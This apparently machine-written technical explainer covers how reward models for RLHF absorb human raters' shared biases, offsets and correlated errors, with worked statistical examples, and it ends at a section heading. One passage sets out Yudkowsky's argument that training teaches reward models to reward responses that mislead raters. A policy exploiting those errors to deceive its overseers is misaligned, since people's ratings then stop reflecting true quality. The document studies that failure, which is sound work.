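# Fitting reward models to human ratings when raters share biases

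## How reward models learn from raters, and the ways raters err

A reward model gives each response from an AI system a numerical score for quality. Developers train it on human judgments as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for turning a language model into a useful assistant. Because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, people judge a sample of answers and the reward model learns to predict their judgments. Developers then use its predictions in place of human judgments to train a second model, the policy, on far more answers than anyone could read.

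Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, describe OpenAI's early work on summarisation. Researchers collected human choices between pairs of machine-written summaries and trained a reward model to predict the choices. They then used a reinforcement learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, to train a policy on the reward model's scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that human judgments of this kind cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, and many newer teams use judgments from other AI models instead. Outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI judgments used to train the latest systems.

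### Two kinds of judgment and two losses

A rating is a score that one rater gives one response on an absolute scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. A pairwise comparison is a rater's choice of the better of two responses. According to Lambert, developers mostly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information, but the two formats overlap. Some interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers one response, on a scale of five or eight points, and developers then keep only which response the rater preferred. Other developers make comparisons from ratings by pairing the top-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

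Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that each comparison carries only one bit of information, and that a rater who sees two poor responses cannot report that both are poor. Ratings record absolute quality, but they depend on how each rater uses the scale.

The usual recipe for ratings is squared-error fitting, or least squares. Write $x$ for a response together with its prompt, $y_j(x)$ for the rating that rater $j$ gives it, and $\hat r(x)$ for the reward model's prediction. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible over the $N$ ratings in the data:

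$$L_{\text{squared}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,j)} \big(y_j(x) - \hat r(x)\big)^2$$

The squared-error loss is the average of the squared gaps between the ratings and the model's predictions. A miss of two points adds four times as much to the loss as a miss of one. If two raters give the same response a 2 and a 4, predicting 3 gives a loss of 1 and predicting 4 gives a loss of 2, so minimizing the loss moves the prediction towards the average of the ratings.

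In one variant, Kharyal and colleagues have people label the movements of simulated robots "bad", "neutral" or "good". Their method converts the model's predictions into ranks and penalises the squared gap between rank and label. In their example, the labels are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or two thirds.

For comparisons, developers usually start from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is the assumption that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward, through the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

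$$P(x \text{ beats } x') = \sigma\big(\hat r(x) - \hat r(x')\big)$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 about 0.88. Training then makes the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x_w,\,x_l)} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x_w) - \hat r(x_l)\big)$$

where $x_w$ is the response that won a comparison and $x_l$ the one that lost. The loss is small when the model puts the winner well ahead and large when it puts the loser ahead. Only differences enter, so adding ten points to every reward would change nothing. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, spell out what this recipe takes for granted: every comparison is a noisy but unbiased measurement of the quality gap between two responses.

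Once the reward model exists, developers train the policy $\pi$ to earn a high score without straying too far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\,\hat r(x)\; -\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting distribution of responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it has moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution is a policy that produces each response $x$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\hat r(x)/\beta}$.

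Because the optimal policy depends exponentially on reward, small rater errors can change it substantially. If the reward model gives a feature an undeserved bonus of $d$, the optimal policy's odds of producing a response with that feature, relative to the same response without it, rise by a factor of $e^{d/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a bonus of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about seven. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut that fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same solution, so rater errors can affect it in the same way.

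### The parts of a rating

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, describe the model of rater error that most earlier work adopted. A rating equals the true reward, plus a bias that may depend on the response, plus random noise that averages to zero. That is enough for one rater. With many raters it helps to split the bias further:

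$$y_j(x) = r(x) + b_j + c(x) + g_j(x) + \varepsilon$$

Essay marking offers a familiar example of each term.

- $r(x)$ is the true quality of the response: how good the essay is by the standard the examiners meant to apply.
- $b_j$ is the rater offset, the constant amount by which rater $j$ scores higher or lower than others. Every school has a teacher who marks everybody down half a grade.
- $c(x)$ is the shared bias, an error that depends on the response and that many raters make in the same direction. Neat handwriting lifts an essay's mark with nearly every marker.
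- $g_j(x)$ is the rater-specific bias that depends on the response. One marker loves cricket and is generous to essays about it.
- $\varepsilon$ is random noise, error that averages to zero for every response. The same marker gives the same essay a 14 before lunch and a 15 after.

Let $c(x)$ be the average response-dependent error over all raters, so that the individual deviations $g_j(x)$ average to zero. Ferrara and colleagues similarly split each annotator's bias towards some attribute into a common mean and a personal deviation.

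The rater slope is how much a rater stretches or compresses the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give the example of a rater who uses only the scores 3, 4 and 5 on a scale of 1 to 7, which hides real differences between responses. Other raters favour the two ends and exaggerate the differences. The slope has no separate term above. If rater $j$ reports $a_j$ times the true quality, the error $(a_j - 1)\,r(x)$ varies between responses and so belongs to $g_j(x)$, or to $c(x)$ to the extent that all raters stretch or compress alike.

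Offsets and slopes are easy to find. Among the 15 raters who scored summaries for OpenAI, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found three who were consistently lenient and three who tended to be severe, one of whom also kept to the middle of the scale. They expect such habits to matter more in AI work than in school testing, where having many trained and calibrated markers reduces the effect of any one person's habits.

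Shared bias is harder to see because it doesn't make raters disagree. Lambert lists several kinds that appear in preference data: credit for length, formatting, a strong opening, and flattering or agreeing with the user. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports a more worrying one from its experiments, in which an assertive tone distorted how many factual errors raters perceived in a text. A contributor to *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, gives the everyday example of a day at a theme park. Queues took up 95% of the time but make up perhaps 30% of the memory, so a rating given afterwards is too high, and most visitors would err the same way.

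An invented example shows why the terms need separate treatment. Three raters score a concise response A and a padded response B from 0 to 100, with no noise in their scores.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 70 | 60 |
| Shared bias | 0 | +15 |
| Rating by rater 1 (offset +10, own bias towards B +5) | 80 | 90 |
| Rating by rater 2 (offset −10, own bias towards B −5) | 60 | 60 |
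| Rating by rater 3 (no offset, no own bias) | 70 | 75 |
| Average rating | 70 | 75 |

The raters' scores for response B differ by as much as 30 points, but those differences cancel out in the average. The 15-point bias they share remains, and it ranks the worse response first. If all three raters had given B exactly 75, they would have agreed perfectly and the ranking would have been just as wrong. How much raters disagree is therefore a poor guide to how biased they are.

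Tiredness can cause systematic error, because raters who work under the same conditions can drift in the same direction at the same time. For one rater on one evening, the error may be random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats errors that arise from the rater's condition as systematic because they push one way within a class of prompts and can be correlated across raters. Even a small shift in the chance of preferring one response, from 0.50 to 0.53, can give one style of response a steady advantage if it recurs across a whole class of prompts.

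Some theorists assume away the most harmful biases, those that reverse the order of two responses. Ji and colleagues object to the additive model because it allows such reversals, and they propose a model in which raters may distort quality but on average keep the order right. In their example, a response with a true quality of 0.5 gets an average rating of 0.25, and one with a true quality of 0.9 gets 0.81. They think a real rater's bias should not prevent the rater from identifying the best option on average. That seems right for raters who only exaggerate, but it seems not to fit raters who give credit for length or an assertive tone, since that credit can lift a worse response over a better one.

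### What counts as an error

All of this assumes that $r(x)$ exists, as methods that learn rewards from people generally do. Ji and colleagues state explicitly that there is a true reward function, that nobody can observe it, and that human judgments are evidence about it. For their proofs, Kharyal and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the person has a fixed reward function and sorts behaviour into rating classes without noise. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, traces the idea behind these assumptions, that human wants can be reduced to a single measure, back through Bentham's calculus of pleasures to the Port-Royal Logic of 1662.

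People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of single numbers can reproduce those preferences. The theme park visitor poses a different problem, because it is not obvious whether the true value of the day is how it felt hour by hour or how it felt in retrospect. A developer has to choose one as the true value before a rating based on the other can count as an error.

Some disagreement between raters comes from mistakes, such as missing a false date in a summary, and some from preferences, such as wanting brief rather than thorough answers. A difference in preference still enters $g_j(x)$, though neither rater is wrong. Pooling such raters produces an average rater whom Raj, in *PEBS*, calls "nobody in particular". Ratings of the OpenAI summaries only partly support the expectation that raters agree more closely where facts settle the matter. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish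 report that pairs of raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time for factual accuracy and much less often for overall quality. But weighted kappa, which allows for chance agreement and near misses, was nearly the same for the two (0.50 against 0.47).

Whether a shared preference counts as a bias also depends on a decision. If every rater favours longer answers, the raters may be mistaking length for substance, or longer answers may serve readers better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that it is impossible to distinguish these two cases from comparisons alone, and they call the choice between them normative. So $c(x)$ is an error only relative to a standard that someone has set from outside the data.

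### Yudkowsky's statement of the problem

In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of obstacles to safe AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". These errors correspond to the shared term $c(x)$. A model that captures them predicts ratings better than a model of true quality alone, so training pushes the reward model to capture them. The better the fit, the more reliably the reward model gives high scores to responses that lead people into error. In the notation above, the fit approaches $r(x) + c(x)$, and more data of the same kind brings it closer to that sum, not to $r(x)$. Yudkowsky adds that perfectly maximising such a score would kill the people who gave the ratings, which other researchers dispute.

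*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes from earlier experiments that neural networks often tolerate a good deal of random label noise with only moderate loss of performance, but that standard training does not remove errors that all lean in the same direction.

In the comments on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one reader objects that writing a score as true value plus error suggests that the true value is present everywhere in the score, with only a perturbation on top, even though any two unrelated functions have a difference that one could label "error". Another reader defends the sum as natural when the score omits part of what people value or includes ways to trick the overseer, but concedes that treating the error as independent of the true value is a very strong assumption. The objection is fair. Anyone can write a rating as this sum without assuming anything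 about raters, so any claim about them requires further assumptions about the terms, such as independence.

A statistician would divide those claims into separate questions about the errors' mean (do they average to zero for each response?), their dependence (does one rater's error predict another's?) and their distribution (are they normal, or are large errors more common than in a normal distribution?). The questions are separate because ratings can violate any one of these assumptions while meeting the others. A remedy for one violation, such as hiring more raters to average out noise, may do nothing for another.

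## What squared error recovers when errors are biased or correlated

The example of a 2 and a 4 in the previous section showed squared-error fitting pulling a prediction towards the average of the ratings. The same holds for a whole population of responses. Write $\mu(x)$ for the average rating of response $x$ over the raters who might score it. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, a textbook on regression, shows that for any prediction function $m$

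$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-m(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(x)-m(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\big]$$

This follows from splitting the gap $y-m(x)$ into $(y-\mu(x)) + (\mu(x)-m(x))$ and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because the ratings of a response deviate from their own average by zero on average. The $(y-\mu(x))^2$ term averages to the scatter among ratings of the same response, which no reward model can remove, so the loss is lowest when the remaining term is zero, at $m(x)=\mu(x)$. The proof requires only that the averages and variances exist, so it holds even when errors are lopsided or larger on some responses than on others.

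Substituting the parts of a rating from the previous section shows what the average contains:

$$\mu(x) = r(x) + c(x) + \mathbb{E}\big[b_j + g_j(x)\mid x\big]$$

With unlimited ratings and a flexible enough model, random noise averages out, and the fit for each response approaches the sum of its true quality $r(x)$, the shared bias, and the average offset and personal bias of the raters who score it. The fit is a consistent estimate of $r(x)$, up to a constant, only if the shared bias and these rater averages are the same for every response.

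A low loss is not evidence that these conditions hold. On the six ratings in the previous section's table, a reward model that predicted the true qualities of the two responses, 70 and 60, would have a loss of 220.8, while one that predicted their average ratings, 70 and 75, would have a loss of 108.3. The difference of 112.5 is the average squared bias, $(0^2+15^2)/2$. A developer who compared the two models on fresh ratings from the same three people would therefore choose the biased one, which would be the right choice if the aim were to predict ratings.

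### Models too simple to match the average

A reward model can represent only some functions. If $\mu(x)$ is not among them, Ding's decomposition still applies, and the best available model is the one with the smallest average squared distance from $\mu(x)$. For a linear model, *Inference for Projection Parameters in Linear Regression* (2023) calls the coefficients of this function "projection parameters". Ordinary least squares estimates them whether or not the true relation is linear.

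"Nearest" depends on which responses the developer collected. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) makes the general point that when a model has the wrong shape, it matters where the data fall. Suppose responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words get average ratings of 2, 4, 4 and 2. A straight line rises by 2 points per hundred words if it is fitted to the two shorter lengths, falls by 2 if it is fitted to the two longer ones, and is flat at 3 if it is fitted to all four with equal weight. The raters behave identically in all three cases. The line fitted to the shorter responses also predicts a rating of 8 for a 400-word response, when the actual average is 2.

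Withholding an input such as the word count from a simple model filters out only the part of a shared bias that is unrelated to the inputs the model still receives. If long responses also have more headings, the weight on headings will pick up some of the bias toward length. A neural network that reads the whole text has access to its length even without a word count.

### What the Gauss–Markov conditions deliver

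The classical theory of least squares separates errors that move the target from errors that only make the estimate noisier. It assumes that the average rating is a weighted sum of known features of the response. Stack the ratings in a vector $y$, the features in a matrix $X$ with one row per rating, and the errors in a vector $u$, so that $y = X\theta + u$ with unknown weights $\theta$. The least-squares estimate is

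$$\hat\theta = (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y = \theta + (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}u$$

The Gauss–Markov theorem places these conditions on the errors:

- Zero conditional mean: the errors average to zero whatever the features, $\mathbb{E}[u\mid X]=0$.
- Equal variance: every error has the same variance $\sigma^2$.
- No correlation: one error carries no linear information about another.

It also requires that no feature be an exact combination of the others, since otherwise the inverse in the formula doesn't exist.

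The first condition alone makes the estimate unbiased. If the errors average to zero, so does the second term on the right, and $\hat\theta$ equals $\theta$ on average. The errors' variances and correlations don't affect this result because, as *A Modern Gauss-Markov Theorem?* (2022) notes, the expected value of any estimator that is linear in the ratings depends only on the ratings' averages.

If zero-mean errors also have equal variance and are uncorrelated, the least squares estimate has variance $\sigma^2(X^{\top}X)^{-1}$, and no other linear unbiased estimator has a smaller one. Ding proves this by showing that the variance of any other linear unbiased estimator equals the variance of least squares plus the variance of the difference between the two estimates, which cannot be negative. The result does not require normally distributed errors. Ding also points out that with many features,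 a slightly biased estimator can be more accurate overall if its variance is much lower.

The theorem applies exactly to a reward model only if the developer freezes the language model inside it and trains a single linear layer on top. If training changes the whole network, $X$ changes too. Ding's decomposition does not depend on linearity, so even for flexible models, the average error determines which function the fit approaches, while variances and correlations determine how noisy the fit is.

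### Rater offsets and who scores what

Suppose rater A adds 1 point to every response and rater B subtracts 1. Both also add 0.5 to long responses. They score two responses, one long and one short, each with a true quality of 3, and there is no random noise.

| | Long response | Short response | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Rating by A | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Rating by B | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
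| Average if both raters score both | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Fit if A scores only the long one and B only the short one | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

If both raters score both responses, their offsets cancel and only the shared half point is left. Having every rater score every response is expensive, but a developer can get much of the benefit by assigning raters at random. Rater A is then equally likely to score any response, so the average rater offset is the same for every response. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the ranking of responses nor the optimal policy.

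Assigning raters at random adds variance. If a coin toss decides which rater scores each response, the gap between the long response and the short one is 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 or −1.5 with equal probability. These values average 0.5, but the gap for any single pair can be far off. If the offsets vary as much as the random noise does, each rating has twice the error variance, and the developer needs about twice as many ratings for the same precision. This estimate assumes that each rating comes from a different person. When one person scores hundreds of responses, the same offset enters all of those ratings, so their errors are correlated.

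Now suppose A scores only long responses and B only short ones. The ratings are 4.5 and 2, so the reward model's estimate of the effect of length is 2.5 points. A million more ratings collected in the same way would give the same estimate. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The rater's identity affects the rating and is correlated with length, but the model has no term for it, so the estimate for length includes the difference between raters.

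The size of the error follows a simple rule. Let $f$ be A's share of the long responses minus A's share of the short ones. A's ratings are 2 points higher than B's for the same response, so

$$\text{fitted effect of length} = 0.5 + 2f$$

Random assignment makes $f$ zero. If A scores three quarters of the long responses and a quarter of the short ones, $f$ is 0.5 and the fitted effect is 1.5. If A scores all the long responses and none of the short ones, $f$ is 1 and the fitted effect is 2.5. If A scores a quarter of the long responses and three quarters of the short ones, $f$ is −0.5 and the fitted effect is −0.5, so the reward model would penalise length even though both raters reward it.

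Developers often have good reasons not to assign raters at random. They send code to programmers and medical questions to doctors. If one strict doctor scores every response to a medical question, the strictness is harmless when choosing among those responses, because it lowers all their scores by the same amount. But a reward model learns the value of features such as length from all its questions together. If the doctors are strict and medical responses tend to be long, the model can learn part of that strictness as a penalty on length that applies to every question.

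### Why rater terms need overlap

The obvious fix is to give the model a term for each rater, and this works in the three-quarters design. Rater A gives long responses 4.5 and short ones 4, while rater B gives them 2.5 and 2. Both raters score long responses 0.5 higher than short ones, and A scores responses of equal length 2 points higher than B does. A fit with rater terms recovers both differences. The 0.5 for length stays in the reward model because both raters share it, and a rater term can only absorb differences between raters.

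The repair fails when separation is complete. Every rating of a long response comes from A, so the column of $X$ that marks "long" is identical to the column that marks "scored by A", and the inverse in the least-squares formula does not exist. The data determine only the total gap of 2.5. In this example, length truly accounts for 0.5 of it and the raters for 2, but length could also account for all of it, or for −1 with a rater gap of 3.5. All three splits fit the ratings perfectly, and even unlimited data of the same kind would not distinguish them, so the effect of length is not identifiable. A method that shrinks rater offsets towards zero will still return an answer, but its assumptions about the offsets determine the split.

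In principle, a little overlap is enough to estimate A's offset from B. If A also scores a few short responses, comparing the two raters' scores shows that A gives 4 where B gives 2. The overlap can even be indirect, with A scoring long and medium responses, B scoring medium and short ones, and the medium responses linking the two scales. This assumes that A's offset is constant. If A is generous only to long responses, the offset estimated from the medium ones will be wrong for the long ones.

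The repair also requires knowing who gave each rating. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that the data available to outside researchers do not reliably include rater identities and often lack detailed records of how tasks were routed. Without those records, researchers cannot fit the rater terms or check whether assignment was close to random.

### Correlated errors and the effective number of ratings

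Errors can average to zero and still be correlated. A rater may be in a generous mood for a whole afternoon, and raters trained by the same manager may read an unclear guideline the same way.

Take $n$ errors, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

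$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar u) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big] = \sigma^2\Big[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of error variance that is common to the group. Correlation inflates the variance of an average by the factor $1+(n-1)\rho$, called the Kish design effect. Dividing $n$ by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent ratings whose average would have the same variance. The right-hand form of the equation shows that the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, so the effective sample size never exceeds $1/\rho$.

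| Correlation $\rho$ | 10 ratings are worth | 100 ratings are worth | 1,000 ratings are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even a small correlation between raters matters a great deal when there are many of them. Solving the formula for the number of ratings shows that a developer needs $n_0(1-\rho)/(1-n_0\rho)$ correlated ratings to match $n_0$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, it takes 9 ratings to match 5 independent ones, and 81 to match 9. No number of ratings can match 10 independent ones, a limit that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) describes as infeasibility, because additional judgments become nearly redundant.

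The limit applies to each group, so spreading the work over more groups helps. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group. The design effect is 20.9, so the thousand raters count as about 48 independent raters. At a correlation of 0.2, they count as 25. Splitting the same thousand into fifty groups of 20 would cut the design effect to 2.9 at a correlation of 0.1, and they would count as about 345.

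Those correlations are illustrations, and the paper states that nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among people who rate responses for RLHF. It has been measured for AI raters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same items ten times each. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt on one benchmark, VerifyBench, the correlation between repeats was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty added almost nothing, raising the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123. These figures describe repeated ratings by a single model, and different people should agree less closely.

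*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* offers some contrary evidence from votes on Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbot responses. Allowing for any pattern of correlation among votes on the same prompt left the estimated uncertainty almost unchanged, with a median inflation factor of 1.000, because visitors hardly ever reuse a prompt and most prompts therefore have only one vote. This result is reassuring about correlation within prompts but provides little evidence about correlation within a rater or a workforce.

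Correlated errors with zero mean do not change the function that a fitted reward model is estimating. The estimate is noisier than the number of ratings suggests, and it approaches the right function only as the number of separate groups grows. The usual formula for its uncertainty, $\sigma^2(X^{\top}X)^{-1}$, is also wrong because it treats every rating as independent. In the study of repeated AI ratings, treating the ten ratings this way would have understated the standard error by a factor of 2.8 at the median on VerifyBench. Analysts can correct the stated uncertainty without changing the fit by treating each group as the unit of evidence.

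Correlated errors can make comparisons more accurate. When one rater scores two responses, an error common to both cancels in the difference, whose variance is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ rather than $2\sigma^2$. For example, a generous mood that raises both scores equally biases their average but not their difference. This is another reason to have each rater score a mixture of responses.

### What generalised least squares can correct

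Generalised least squares is the standard remedy for correlated errors or errors of unequal size. If $\Omega$ describes the variances and correlations of the errors, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{GLS}} = (X^{\top}\Omega^{-1}X)^{-1}X^{\top}\Omega^{-1}y$$

Generalized least squares in effect gives less weight to ratings that repeat information in other ratings. *What Estimators Are Unbiased For Linear Models?* (2022) credits Alexander Aitken with proving in 1935 that this estimator has the smallest variance among linear unbiased estimators when the error covariance matrix $\Omega$ is known up to a constant factor.

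Suppose three people rate the same response, each with an error variance of 1. Two are colleagues whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the third rater's error is uncorrelated with theirs. A plain average gives each rating a weight of one third and has a variance of 0.511. Generalised least squares gives the colleagues' ratings weights of about 0.26 each and the third rating 0.47, which lowers the variance to 0.474. The gain is modest, and it would vanish if all three errors were equally correlated, because the best weights would then be equal.

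Now suppose all three raters add half a point because the response is long. Both averages are then half a point too high, because the weights in each add up to 1 and every rating contains the same error. More generally, if the shared bias is itself a weighted sum of the features, $X\gamma$, the ratings are $y = X(\theta+\gamma)+u$, and the estimate centres on $\theta+\gamma$ for every choice of $\Omega$. Ding proves that weighted estimates of this kind are unbiased for any fixed weighting, but the proof assumes that the average rating is $X\theta$. When the average is $X(\theta+\gamma)$, the same proof shows that no weighting will remove $\gamma$.

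When raters are randomly assigned and each rating comes from a different person, rater offsets leave the errors uncorrelated and equally variable. Ordinary least squares is then already best, so generalised least squares adds nothing. If each rater scores many responses, the offsets make the errors correlated, and generalised least squares can help.

When assignment is non-random, as in the three-quarters design, a fit that allows for correlation within each rater's work relies more on comparisons between responses that the same person scored. As each rater's workload grows, the fitted effect of length moves from 1.5 towards 0.5. This gain comes from overlap, as it does when the developer adds rater terms directly. With complete separation there are no such comparisons, so the estimate remains 2.5. Aitken's guarantee does not cover either design, because leaving out the raters breaks the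 zero-mean condition.

Even for correlated errors, the method has a practical weakness, because the developer doesn't know $\Omega$ and has to estimate it from the ratings. This estimation adds its own error, and in small samples the result can be less precise than ordinary least squares.

### Shared bias and the size of the data

When every rater errs in the same direction on a response, the average squared error of the mean rating is

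$$c(x)^2+\sigma^2\Big[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big]$$

If raters share a bias of 0.5 on a long response of true quality 3, and their other errors are independent with variance 1, then with four ratings the squared bias and the variance each contribute 0.25 to the expected squared error of the mean rating. With a hundred ratings, the variance contributes 0.01 and the squared bias still contributes 0.25.

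More ratings also make the developer more confident in the wrong value. With four ratings, an interval of two standard errors either side of a typical average runs from 2.5 to 4.5 and contains the true value. With a hundred, it runs from 3.3 to 3.7, and with ten thousand, from 3.48 to 3.52. All three are reasonable intervals for the average rating, but if the developer treats them as intervals for quality, the two narrower ones exclude the true value.

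The shift from 0.50 to 0.53 in the previous section behaves in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes one way to produce it, in which a fifth of the judgments come from raters whose condition raises the chance of one choice by 15 percentage points. The overall chance rises by 3 points whether the raters are independent or highly correlated, but correlation makes the shift harder to notice. With 1,000 independent judgments of an evenly balanced pair, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a 3-point shift is barely detectable. If correlation makes those 1,000 judgments equivalent to only 48 independent ones, the standard error is over 7 points and the shift can't be distinguished from noise. The reward model is trained on the shifted judgments in both cases.

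### Bias within one pool, correlation across pools

Whether an error counts as correlation or as bias can depend on which raters the developer has in mind. Suppose each vendor's raters share a habit, such as docking points for informal language, and the habit differs between vendors. Let $h_p(x)$ be the resulting error for vendor $p$, and suppose these errors average to zero over all vendors.

When a developer draws raters from many vendors, $h_p(x)$ varies randomly between vendors. It makes the errors of raters at the same vendor correlated, which produces the $\rho$ in the formula, and it averages out as the number of vendors grows. When a developer uses a single vendor, $h_p(x)$ is a fixed error in every rating of a given response. Adding raters from that vendor makes the average rating converge to $r(x)+c(x)+h_p(x)$, so the vendor's habit is in practice a shared bias.

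The first part of the variance formula, $\rho\sigma^2$, is both the variance that remains with unlimited ratings from one pool and the average squared bias of a pool picked at random. With $\sigma^2=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, a single pool is typically off by about 0.32, however many raters it has. With $K$ independent pools, the first part becomes $\rho\sigma^2/K$, so ten pools reduce the typical error to about 0.1.

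The single-vendor developer cannot detect this error from the scatter of the ratings, because colleagues' ratings of the same response differ only through the part of their errors that they don't share. From a hundred ratings of one response in that pool, the developer would calculate a standard error of about 0.095. The true typical error is 0.33, more than three times as large.

Panels of AI judges show how hard it can be to find rater pools that are really separate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten judges on 1,133 pairs of responses and found an average error correlation of 0.206 between judges, so even a unanimous verdict carried only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Using different models reduced the correlation but left much of it in place. It averaged 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges built from the same model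 with different random seeds. On the main set of judges, neither model family nor prompt style explained the shared errors in any simple way. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate. Its figure of two effective votes implies an average correlation of roughly 0.44, though the estimate applies to those judges on that one dataset.

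These correlations come from comparing right and wrong verdicts across many items, so they probably reflect $c(x)$ in part, through items that mislead nearly every judge. They may also partly reflect differences in difficulty. If every judge has a 5% chance of error on easy items and 30% on hard ones, their errors will be correlated across items, yet a large enough panel of otherwise independent judges will still get the hard ones right. An average correlation cannot separate the two explanations; that requires comparing the panel's verdicts on particular items with judgments from outside the pool.

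A wider pool of raters turns some shared bias into noise that averages out. Recruiting from several vendors does this for habits specific to one vendor, and recruiting from several countries may do it for national habits. Any bias that all the available raters share, such as credit for length if they all give it, remains in $c(x)$ and in the fitted reward.

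## What normality contributes, and what robust losses can repair

Squared error has a second justification besides its convergence to the average rating. Suppose each rating equals the reward model's prediction plus an error, and the errors are independent and normal with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$. The probability density of all $N$ ratings is then a product of $N$ bell curves:

$$\prod_{(x,\,j)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y_j(x)-\hat r(x))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

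Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\frac{N}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{(x,\,j)}\big(y_j(x)-\hat r(x)\big)^2$$

The first term does not depend on the reward model, so the model that makes the ratings most probable is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. The densities multiply because the errors are independent, and every rating gets the same weight because the errors have equal variance. The errors are squared because the normal density has a squared error in its exponent. If the errors instead followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the same steps would lead to minimizing the sum of absolute errors.

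As shown in the previous section, least squares converges to the average rating even when the errors are not normal, so this derivation does not make normality a requirement.

Normality does make least squares more efficient. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, least squares has the lowest variance of any linear unbiased estimator, and with normal errors it has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator, linear or not. With many normal ratings, the median has about 1.57 times the variance of the mean, so the median of 157 ratings is about as precise as the mean of 100. With Laplace errors, the median has half the variance of the mean. Heavy tails therefore make least squares less efficient, and they cause separate problems when a policy is optimised against the reward model.

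Normality also gives exact confidence intervals in small samples. With four independent normal ratings, an interval of 3.18 estimated standard errors on either side of their mean contains the true average rating exactly 95% of the time. With hundreds of ratings, using 1.96 standard errors works well enough without normality, so exact intervals matter more for a small audit than for training a reward model.

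Neither benefit affects bias. If every rater adds half a point, the exact interval is an interval for quality plus half a point.

### Where normal errors come from

The usual reason to expect normal errors is the central limit theorem. A rating's error may combine dozens of influences, such as how closely the rater read, what the previous response was like and how one sentence struck them. If these influences are independent and none dominates, their sum is roughly normal, whatever their individual distributions.

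The argument fails when raters share one large influence. Suppose the small influences have a combined standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale, half the responses are long, and every rater gives long responses 15 extra points. The errors then form two humps, one around 0 and one around 15.

The developer would not see these humps, because nobody observes the errors. The developer can instead plot the residuals, which are the gaps between the ratings and the fitted model's predictions. If the model has learned the 15-point bonus, the residuals have a single hump around zero, so a normal-looking residual plot is no evidence against shared bias.

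### Bounded scales and careless raters

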